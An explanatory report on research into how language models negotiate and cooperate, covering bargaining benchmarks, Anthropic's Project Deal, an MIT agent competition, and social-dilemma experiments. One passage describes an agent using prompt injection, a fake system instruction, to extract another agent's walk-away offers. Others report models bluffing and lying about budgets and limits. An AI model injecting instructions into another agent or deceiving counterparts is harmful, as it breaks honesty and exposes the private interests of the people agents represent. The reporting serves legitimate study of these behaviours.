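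To find which step was failing, Zhang and colleagues gave some models extra information. In one condition, they gave the model the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits, given the conversation so far, so the model did not have to infer them. In another, they told the model the actual traits.

Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its usual result and the near-optimal strategy. Telling it the traits closed the whole gap, and it did slightly better than the calculated strategy, which is an approximation. Opus could therefore carry out a good strategy when it knew everything relevant, but it chose poorly when it had to act on probabilities. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, gained little from either kind of help and couldn't carry out a good strategy even when it knew everything relevant.

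This seems to contradict the car experiment, where agents that knew the other side's priorities still bargained badly, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. When price is the only issue, an agent that knows the other side's limit needs to do little more than make an offer just inside it and hold. An agent that knows how the other side ranks ten terms still has far more to work out, including what to ask for in return for each concession. Claude Opus 4.7 is also newer than the models Cosentino and colleagues used.

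All 13 models took a smaller share, by up to six percentage points, when the program's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when they gave few clues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much in response to a friendly tone and reacting badly to pressure. The leading models' estimates of the program's traits also did not improve over ten rounds. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but finished in the lower half of the ranking.

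Strong reasoning models therefore do well at finding the best offer when they know the other side's limit, which is the part of getting a larger share that most resembles a mathematics problem. They do less well when that limit is hidden, as it usually is in real negotiations.

### A model trained to haggle

Developers can also train a model directly on bargaining, with the same method that works for mathematics. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and each side could send up to six messages.

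The reward for a deal is the buyer's budget minus the price, divided by the budget minus the seller's cost. When a profitable deal is possible, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. One product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. Paying $56 would earn the buyer 0, while paying $30 would earn 26 ÷ 32.76, or about 0.79.

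Among other things, training taught the model to bluff. Before training, it opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it went straight to its limit of $56. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and said it could go no higher, although its limit was still $56. The seller accepted $30.

The model took about 60 training steps of 512 negotiations each to reach this result. It quickly learned to open with low offers, but sellers began to walk away and fewer deals closed. It then raised its opening offers somewhat, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues credit the later success to better persuasion.

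On 128 products that it had not seen in training, the trained model earned an average reward of 0.766, compared with 0.013 before training. Liu and colleagues also tested several other models with reasoning on and off:

| Buyer | Average reward, on / off | Deals closed, on / off | Share of surplus in closed deals, on / off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 / 0.354 | 91.8% / 84.4% | 43.8% / 42.9% |
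| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.324 / 0.261 | 91.8% / 85.9% | 32.7% / 32.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.234 / 0.286 | 77.5% / 78.1% | 34.9% / 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.117 / −0.063 | 67.0% / 58.4% | 17.2% / 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.007 / −0.218 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 9.5% / 5.0% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 close more deals but hardly changed their share of the deals they closed. Even GPT-5.4's overall gain of 0.048 could be due to chance, since the two averages have standard errors of 0.021 and 0.025. The two smallest models, which often offered more than they were allowed to spend without reasoning, had the clearest gains. Qwen3-30B went over budget in 25% of negotiations without reasoning and 6% with it.

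The trained model's lead could mean that general reasoning transfers poorly to haggling, or only that the model had learned to beat one seller. The main test used the same seller model as the training, so Liu and colleagues ran another with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The trained model's reward fell to 0.408. But GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer also fell by more than half, to 0.182, so much of the drop came from facing a tougher seller. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 both as the average over all negotiations and as the average over completed deals, although a quarter of the negotiations ended without a deal. If the figure covers only completed deals, the overall average is about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

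So the model learned more than how to beat a single opponent. But the training covered only one game, in which the model always bought and price was the only issue. The trained buyer also failed to reach a deal with the GPT-5.4 seller 25% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.4. Failed deals can waste surplus that the two sides could have shared, a loss the reward does not account for.

The case for weak transfer is reasonable but incomplete. GPT-5.4 is a far stronger general model than the small model that had practiced negotiating, yet it took about half as much. However, Liu and colleagues told every buyer only to pay as little as possible, not to open at a seventh of the list price and bluff about its budget. GPT-5.4 may be able to use these tactics but tend not to. Liang and Xu similarly found that equally capable models from different companies kept different amounts of surplus.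 Liu and colleagues' experiment does show that a small research group can train a model to be much better at claiming value without making it better at mathematics.

### Represented by a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how differences between models affect the people those models represent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

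Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterward.

Across the 782 deals in all four runs, Anthropic compared prices for items that sold more than once. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. In the two mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

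Some of this advantage may come from finding better customers rather than from haggling. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby for $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could overstate the effect on price if Opus found better opportunities.

People barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They chose after seeing the results of all four runs, without knowing which model had produced which. The runs gave them different sets of items, so someone who liked a new purchase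 could easily overlook a few lost dollars. With so few participants, the survey can't rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

Project Deal compares whole models, so it shows that a better model can be worth money to the person it represents, but not that better reasoning was the reason. The participants were also colleagues at an AI company trading spare belongings, so they had little reason to exploit each other. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar but smaller effect in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers with evenly matched agents. One agent in that research with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900.

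Telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Buyers who did so didn't pay significantly less.

### Warmth, preparation and trickery

All the agents in the MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any difference between them came from their instructions. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, knew that the organizers would score their agents on the value they claimed, the total value created, the impression they left on the other side and how quickly they finished. The agents played 180,098 negotiations, some over a single price and others over several issues, as in a rental or employment contract.

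The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate each prompt for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness in pursuing the agent's own interests. Warm agents claimed more value on average, but only because they reached more deals. When a negotiation ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less in the multi-issue games, while dominant agents earned more in both kinds of game. Dominant agents lost much of that advantage because they more often failed to reach a deal.

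How much warmth helps therefore depends on how much a negotiator loses when there is no deal. In the competition, agents that failed to reach a deal earned nothing in the price games and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the others. A seller with many other interested buyers loses less by walking away, and might do better with a more dominant agent.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and that fairness didn't matter. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left a good impression.

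The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared in writing before each negotiation. It analyzed its role and goals, judged how much each issue mattered and set a walk-away point. The prompt that earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations also included step-by-step preparation, and it ranked in the 99th percentile for value creation. This suggests that intermediate steps can help a model that doesn't normally reason before answering. However, this wasn't a controlled test, because the top-scoring prompt also included detailed advice from negotiation research and told the agent to hide its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini may also have had more to gain from preparation than most models, since it often accepted loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study.

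Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to get the other side's limit instead of inferring it. Prompt injection means placing instructions to an AI in text that it is supposed to treat only as information. Inject+Voss sent what looked like a system instruction, which asked its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promised that the list would stay hidden. Whenever the counterpart later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

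The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. Its success reflects GPT-4o-mini's weak security more than negotiating skill, since a person would be unlikely to mistake the message for a command. Still, an AI delegate needs to protect its principal's private information as well as bargain, because it loses most of its advantage if it reveals its limit when asked, however well it reasons.

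### Do better models claim more?

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models don't negotiate better. They compared human negotiators with four leading language models, both in conversation and with numerical offers alone, and in six scenarios that gave one side more power. To compare bargaining styles, they fitted a curve to each series of offers and measured whether concessions came steadily or in a short burst. People adjusted smoothly to the situation and to the other side. The models tended to start at one extreme of the range where a deal was possible and move toward a fixed target, whether or not they had the stronger position.

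Later results support part of that conclusion. In the car experiment, the final price was linked to the opening price, which is consistent with models relying on anchors and ignoring their own interests. But the claim that model quality makes no difference is now too strong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini took 19% of the surplus, while the other 12 models took 52–69%. In Project Deal, Opus got clearly better prices than Haiku.

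Progress was less regular among the strong models. GPT-5.5 took 61% of the surplus, up from 53% for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 took 66%, down from 69% for Opus 4.6. Google's Gemma 4, an open model with only 31 billion parameters, took 64%, more than GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger models, which may claim more, but the ranking so far gives little reason to expect this from higher mathematics scores alone.

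## Bargaining when people are at the table

People often refuse small gains that a program designed only to maximize points would accept. Suppose Ruth demands the van and 60% of the clients. Omar would get 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3 he expects from court, and Ruth would get 9.2. If Omar refuses, he loses 0.2 points and Ruth loses 6.2. A negotiator who assumes Omar cares only about his own points will expect him to sign, but he may be willing to give up 0.2 points to stop Ruth from getting what she demands.

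Economists study this behavior with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) note in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that researchers commonly interpret rejecting an unfair offer as punishment, because the person who rejects it gives up money. A hard bargainer that does well against programs could therefore do badly against people. People may also take offense more easily at a machine than at each other, or feel freer to take more from it.

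### Business students and GPT-5

*PieArena* adapts cases from negotiation courses at one American business school. It includes more than 25,000 negotiations between AI agents, using 13 models, and 167 sessions involving students finishing a negotiation course. The two sides could exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each saw only its own payoffs and walk-away value.

In one case, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate salary, bonuses, start date, location, assignment and benefits. Their interests conflict on some of these and match on others, so they can enlarge the surplus by trading. Twenty-three pairs of students captured an average of 0.874 of the largest possible surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 captured 0.960 and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 0.800, and both differences from the students are unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the 13 models did significantly better than the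 students, and six did significantly worse. These averages exclude failed negotiations, but only one of GPT-5's 20 negotiations failed. Counting it as zero would lower GPT-5's average to 0.912.

The researchers then added scaffolding, extra prompts that make a model prepare privately before each message. The model updates a summary of the offers so far and of what the other side seems to want, then plans its next move. With this help, Opus rose to 0.903 and no model did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 barely changed, at 0.970, because it had little room to improve. In a follow-up test of 12 models, the summary alone significantly helped three, and the summary and plan together helped six.

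In these negotiations, students bargained with students and models with copies of themselves. Two other cases put students against GPT-5.

One negotiation was a property sale in which the two sides had only a price to settle and $200,000 of surplus to divide. In the 68 completed deals the researchers analyzed, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus. It took 58% without scaffolding and 62% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

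Some of GPT-5's lead may come from its role, since it always bought and the student always sold. In the other price-only case, where models played both roles, *PieArena* estimates with a statistical model that the player in one role would take about 60% of the surplus even if both players were equally skilled. If buying was easier by a similar margin in the property sale, the role would explain most of GPT-5's lead over the students, but if selling was easier, the result understates its lead.

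The other case was a job offer with seven issues to negotiate. Students played each role equally often and received coaching on multi-issue bargaining just beforehand. In 40 completed deals against GPT-5 with scaffolding, they took an average of 53.8% of the surplus, which is not significantly different from half. A sample of this size would probably have revealed a medium or large advantage for either side, but could have missed a smaller one.

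Students reached a deal with GPT-5 in 82 of 89 price negotiations and 51 of 55 job negotiations. This is weak evidence that people won't refuse a machine out of spite, because the gains from a deal were hypothetical and students who completed one were entered into a $200 lottery. Someone selling their own property has more reason to be angry about a low offer and wouldn't lose a lottery entry by refusing it.

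The students all came from one school, although the researchers cite a 2011 comparison by Herbst and Schwarz in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students. Every case also had only two parties and fixed payoffs. A real job candidate may not know how much living in another city matters to them until it comes up, and may change their mind afterward.

### Arithmetic and lying

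After each multi-issue negotiation between different models, each model reported how much the final deal was worth to it. *PieArena* checks this figure against the correct total, which gives a direct measure of the model's arithmetic to compare with its bargaining results.

| Model | Own total correct | Surplus found with a copy, without / with scaffolding | Share taken from other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
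| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0.924 / 0.941 | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 0.960 / 0.970 | 55.7% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 95.8% | 0.780 / 0.860 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.800 / 0.903 | 58.9% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% | 0.854 / 0.962 | 50.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0.805 / 0.895 | 46.2% |

The first and last columns come from multi-issue negotiations without scaffolding. GPT-4.1 got its own total right only 5.4% of the time, yet pairs of GPT-4.1 found 0.805 of the surplus in the job case. Pairs of o4-mini, a reasoning model run at high effort, found slightly less, although o4-mini almost always got its total right.

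Arithmetic still seems to help. The four models that found the most surplus without scaffolding (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2) all got their totals right at least 93% of the time. But a model can find a good trade without adding up the whole deal. Ruth, for example, only needs to know that she cares more about the van and Omar cares more about the clients. Scaffolding raised Grok 3's surplus score from 0.854 to 0.962, above that of GPT-5 without scaffolding, even though Grok 3's arithmetic remained just as poor.

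The share a model took had less to do with its arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share in the multi-issue contests, and o4-mini took the smallest. Across 3,270 deals, a side that calculated its total correctly when its counterpart did not took almost exactly the same share as it otherwise would have. That analysis adjusts for which models were playing, so it compares deals where a model calculated correctly with deals where the same model didn't, and it can't rule out that models with better arithmetic generally bargain better.

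Lying was associated with a larger share. GPT-5 read each transcript and both sides' private instructions, then counted false factual claims, such as an invented order from a boss or a false statement of one's own limit. The budget bluff that Liu and colleagues' trained buyer learned would also count as a lie. Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 told 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 32 and Grok 4 told 11. Several models lied much more when price was the only issue. Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 lies per 100 messages in multi-issue cases to 50 in the price-only case, perhaps because a price negotiator has few arguments besides uncheckable claims about costs, deadlines and rival quotes.

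In multi-issue deals, a side that told one more lie per message than its counterpart took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. A more typical difference in lying was associated with an extra 1.9 points. The link is unlikely to be chance, but lying may not be the cause, since a model that bargains hard in a particular negotiation may both lie more and concede less. GPT-5 counted the lies, and its counts are imperfect. They correlated at 0.755 with those of two human readers, but a panel of eight models often disagreed about what was a lie.

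These were one-off negotiations between models, so a liar lost no future business. A second AI judge rated how suitable each negotiator would be for repeat business, and better-rated negotiators took slightly smaller shares. A supplier who learns that a buyer's agent invented a rival quote can refuse to deal with that buyer again, which would cost the buyer far more than two percentage points of one contract.

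### Equal totals from different behavior

Negotiators can reach the same average surplus in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a trading game. Both models date from May 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the comparison shows why equal scores don't make a model a substitute for a person.

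Three players each started with 10 chips of every color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while the other colors had private values between $0.10 and $1.00. For example, a player who valued blue at $0.20 could gain $0.30 by trading one blue chip for one green chip. If the other player valued blue at $0.90, that player would gain $0.40. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in total, and could not talk. The people received their gains in cash.

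In the three-color version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible surplus and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips, and other people often turned them down. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and some of its proposals would have left it worse off. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted its offers. GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips early and then not have them when a better trade came up.

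Qian and colleagues also wrote a program to play the game against copies of itself. It estimated the other players' values from what they had accepted and rejected, then proposed trades that would give it more chips than it gave up. The copies often rejected these proposals, but the program still found 74–80% of the possible surplus, more than either the people or the models. The copies accepted any trade that gave them a gain, whereas a person who cared about equal exchange might have refused many of the same trades.

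Qian and colleagues suggest that people who realized they were facing a generous model might become more demanding, and that repeated dealings with greedy agents might weaken people's habit of proposing fair trades. If so, a model's results with people could change over time even if the model stayed the same. The study did not test either effect, because people played only with people, models with models, and programs with programs.

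### What people offer a machine

Fu and colleagues tested whether people bargain differently with a machine by having 78 people, mostly students in Osaka, divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. One player proposed a division. If the second player rejected it, that player made a counteroffer, and if the first player rejected the counteroffer, they could make one last proposal. If the second player rejected that too, both got nothing. Each new stage reduced a point's value to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second.

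A purely self-interested first player can work backward from the end. In the final stage, they could keep nearly all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer them 60 points in the middle stage, which would also be worth 36 to them. That would leave the second player with 40 points, worth only 16 after one delay. The first player can therefore open by offering 16, and a second player who cares only about money should accept.

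Almost nobody offered so little; people offered other people an average of 41.7 points and GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 openings with a person but only 9 of 130 with the AI. They were less generous to the AI but not ruthless, since they still offered it more than twice what the calculation requires. They may also have expected it to reject a very low offer.

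When the first player offered less than half, people accepted 85.3% of offers from people and 86.0% of offers from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 points in all but two cases, so its acceptance rate doesn't show whether people would accept much lower offers from a machine. Some people rejected 40 even though they could not gain by doing so, since even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them in the next stage.

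GPT-5.4 similarly rejected about a sixth of people's low opening offers, then made counteroffers that would have left it with less than it had just refused. The counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 was enforcing a norm of fairness or had miscalculated how much delay would reduce its payoff, but the model didn't follow the calculated solution in either role.

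In a third version, a participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent earned against someone else, instead of their own earnings. Points that people gave the AI could therefore go to another person, although participants had to infer this from the instructions. Acceptance of low offers from the AI rose to 97.6%, while the offers people made to it stayed about the same, at 38.3. In their simple comparisons, Fu and colleagues treat repeated decisions by 26 people per version as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The result still matters for AI delegates, because they always earn for somebody. The agents in Project Deal also acted for people, but they negotiated only with each other.

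Earlier experiments that Fu and colleagues review had mixed results. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people would pay to bargain with a person instead of an AI. In a repeated ultimatum game, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected unfavorable offers from AI more often than similar offers from people. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little difference overall. In Chen and Huang (2026), people played retailers and negotiated with language models playing suppliers. The results mostly resembled negotiations between people, but the models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, so people may be at the greatest disadvantage when a negotiation is mostly calculation.

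People's beliefs about what a machine will do can also change their strategy. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Players who expect each other to reason this through keep lowering their choices, so the game-theoretic answer is 0. Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The drop came mainly from students who switched to 0, many of them among the strongest strategic reasoners. These students said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

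Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50. The students' overestimate did not hurt them, because any number below 50 would have beaten both models. In a negotiation, someone who overestimates how well an AI has worked out their limit might concede too early. Some students may also have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had thought about the game for longer, since they always played the models after playing people and completing a task in which they predicted others' choices. The experiment took place in April 2024. The models have changed since then, and opinions of AI probably have too.

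### Clients who ask AI for advice

AI can also affect a negotiation between people by advising one of them. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026), lawyers say clients' use of AI makes cases harder to settle. They report it gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers.

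*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) includes similar accounts from two firms. Patrick McEuen, director of operations at an Ohio firm, said some clients announce the outcome they expect based on AI advice, even when it contradicts their lawyers' advice. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, described clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers because of what AI had told them. Both firms now address AI use in their client agreements.

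Disputes can fail to settle when each side expects too much from court. Suppose one chatbot tells Ruth that a judge will award her both the van and the client list, and another tells Omar that he will get both. After subtracting one point for legal fees, each expects 9 points from court. Their best trade gives them 8 each, and no division is worth more than 16 in total, so no deal can give both of them the 9 points they expect. A chatbot with excellent legal reasoning could still make this mistake if it had heard only one side's version of the facts.

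AI could also tell clients what they want to hear. A federal judge in Connecticut warned lawyers in June 2026 that generative AI "aims to please" and can misstate the law, according to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*. The judge was discussing legal research, not settlement.

The lawyers' reports are anecdotal, and none gives the share of cases affected or compares settlement rates between clients who did and didn't consult AI. Clients had unrealistic hopes before chatbots existed, and some may be right to second-guess their lawyers. Lawyers are also more likely to notice when AI has encouraged a client to reject a reasonable offer than when it has persuaded a client to accept one.

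## Willingness to cooperate in social dilemmas

Players in a social dilemma can't turn down a bad offer as negotiators can. Each player decides alone whether to contribute, and those who contribute can't stop the others from sharing the benefit. In the public goods game introduced earlier, a player always ends up with more points by keeping its points than by contributing them. A model that works through the payoffs will reach this conclusion, so better reasoning might make it less cooperative.

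Researchers made this argument about people first. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute than people who took their time. They called the pattern "spontaneous giving and calculated greed". Later experiments produced mixed results, partly because experimenters have little control over how much a person deliberates. They can control this more easily in language models.

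### Experiments on early reasoning models

Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado borrowed the phrase for *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, which tests the same idea on AI. They had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game 100 times in each condition. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced its contributions by 58%.

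Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning and added the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. In their version, each player has 100 points and can either keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting".

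| Models compared (without / with reasoning) | Cooperated in public goods game, of 100 trials | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma, of 100 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 64 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

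Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the effect varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 trials with extended thinking on. DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed in only 23, so a model doesn't need long deliberation to keep its points. Only the Claude and Qwen rows compare the same model with and without thinking. Thinking barely changed Claude's choices but completely reversed Qwen's in the prisoner's dilemma, so its effect must depend on something else about the model.

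Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to count only what a group gained on top of the 100 points each player received every round. Contributions are doubled, so each contribution of 100 adds 100 to the group's total, and four players who contribute in all ten rounds add 4,000. With the starting points included, the totals would be about 7,900 and 4,700. The o1 groups still did much worse, but the relative gap is smaller than in the published figures.

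In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 contributed slightly more. Groups with two of each model settled below 50% cooperation.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Both groups multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result evenly, but only one let its members reward and punish each other. A member of that group could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. Agents could see what others had done but couldn't talk, so they couldn't pledge to contribute if the others did.

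The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and nearly all ended up in the group with sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens, GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

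In the same experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although it also earned less. The higher contributions count against the idea that more reasoning means less giving.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Tokens earned per round | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

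Each agent would have ended a round with 40 tokens if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. Every contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so the contributions at high effort should have raised each agent's earnings to about 47.5, but actual earnings were 37.0. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens, so punishment must account for the missing 10.5. The high-effort figures come from a single run and may not be typical. Still, punishment reduced o3-mini's earnings at high effort more than free-riding did.

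### Cooperation in newer models

Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including several forms of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds in advance.

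Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models were much more alike in games that test strategic reasoning, such as guessing what other players will guess. How often a model cooperated had little to do with the share it demanded in negotiation games.

Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four strongest models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. However, OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, so the company alone would be a poor predictor of how often any one of its models cooperates.

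Two comparisons nearly isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39–40% of the time, with a difference of only half a percentage point between its thinking and non-thinking versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Neither model showed a collapse in cooperation like the one Li and Shirado saw in Qwen3-30B.

Cooperation also moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google as their models became more capable:

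| Company | Model | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Better reasoning does not reliably reduce cooperation, because Google's models did not become less cooperative as their reasoning improved. Cooperation declined among OpenAI's models, but not in all the newer ones. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

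The models in that table all faced the same kinds of opponents, but comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. The smaller models played each other as well as fixed programs, while most of the strongest models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the programs, with a single trial of each combination. Many models respond to what their opponent does, so their cooperation rates depend partly on whom they played. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so its average of 71.5% would fall if it met more defectors.

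A model's behavior in the last round shows more about why it cooperates. A player who cares only about points should defect then, because the other player can no longer retaliate. If both players expect this, neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't fully follow this reasoning, and typically 10–20% still cooperate in the last round.

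Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round one and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and stayed above 54% through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Gemini's pattern fits a player that cooperates to keep its partner cooperating. Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, as Affonso suggests, but the experiment can't rule out that it doesn't reason backward from the last round in these games.

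A model's average cooperation rate may also not show how well it chooses whom to cooperate with. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents. One script rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and the other cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating while it took the larger share. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which all have built-in reasoning, cooperated 91.2% of the time with the generous script and 17.7% with the exploitative one. Older models without built-in reasoning distinguished less sharply between the two scripts.

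The newer models also cooperated more with opponents described as cooperative. Pictures of the opponents' facial expressions, shown after each round, had no clear overall effect on the newer models, although they had influenced the older ones. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning.

### The goal a model assumes

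A simpler explanation for the low cooperation in the 2025 experiments is that o1 took its task to be maximizing its own points. Defecting is the correct way to do that in a game played once, so its 20% contribution rate would reflect the goal it assumed rather than a missing ability.

The prompts left the models to decide whose points mattered. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal. Li and Shirado explained the payoffs and added that everything else, including "future interaction", was uncertain. In one of GPT-4o's five-step trials, the final step was to account for uncertainty and maximize self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to pursue self-interest.

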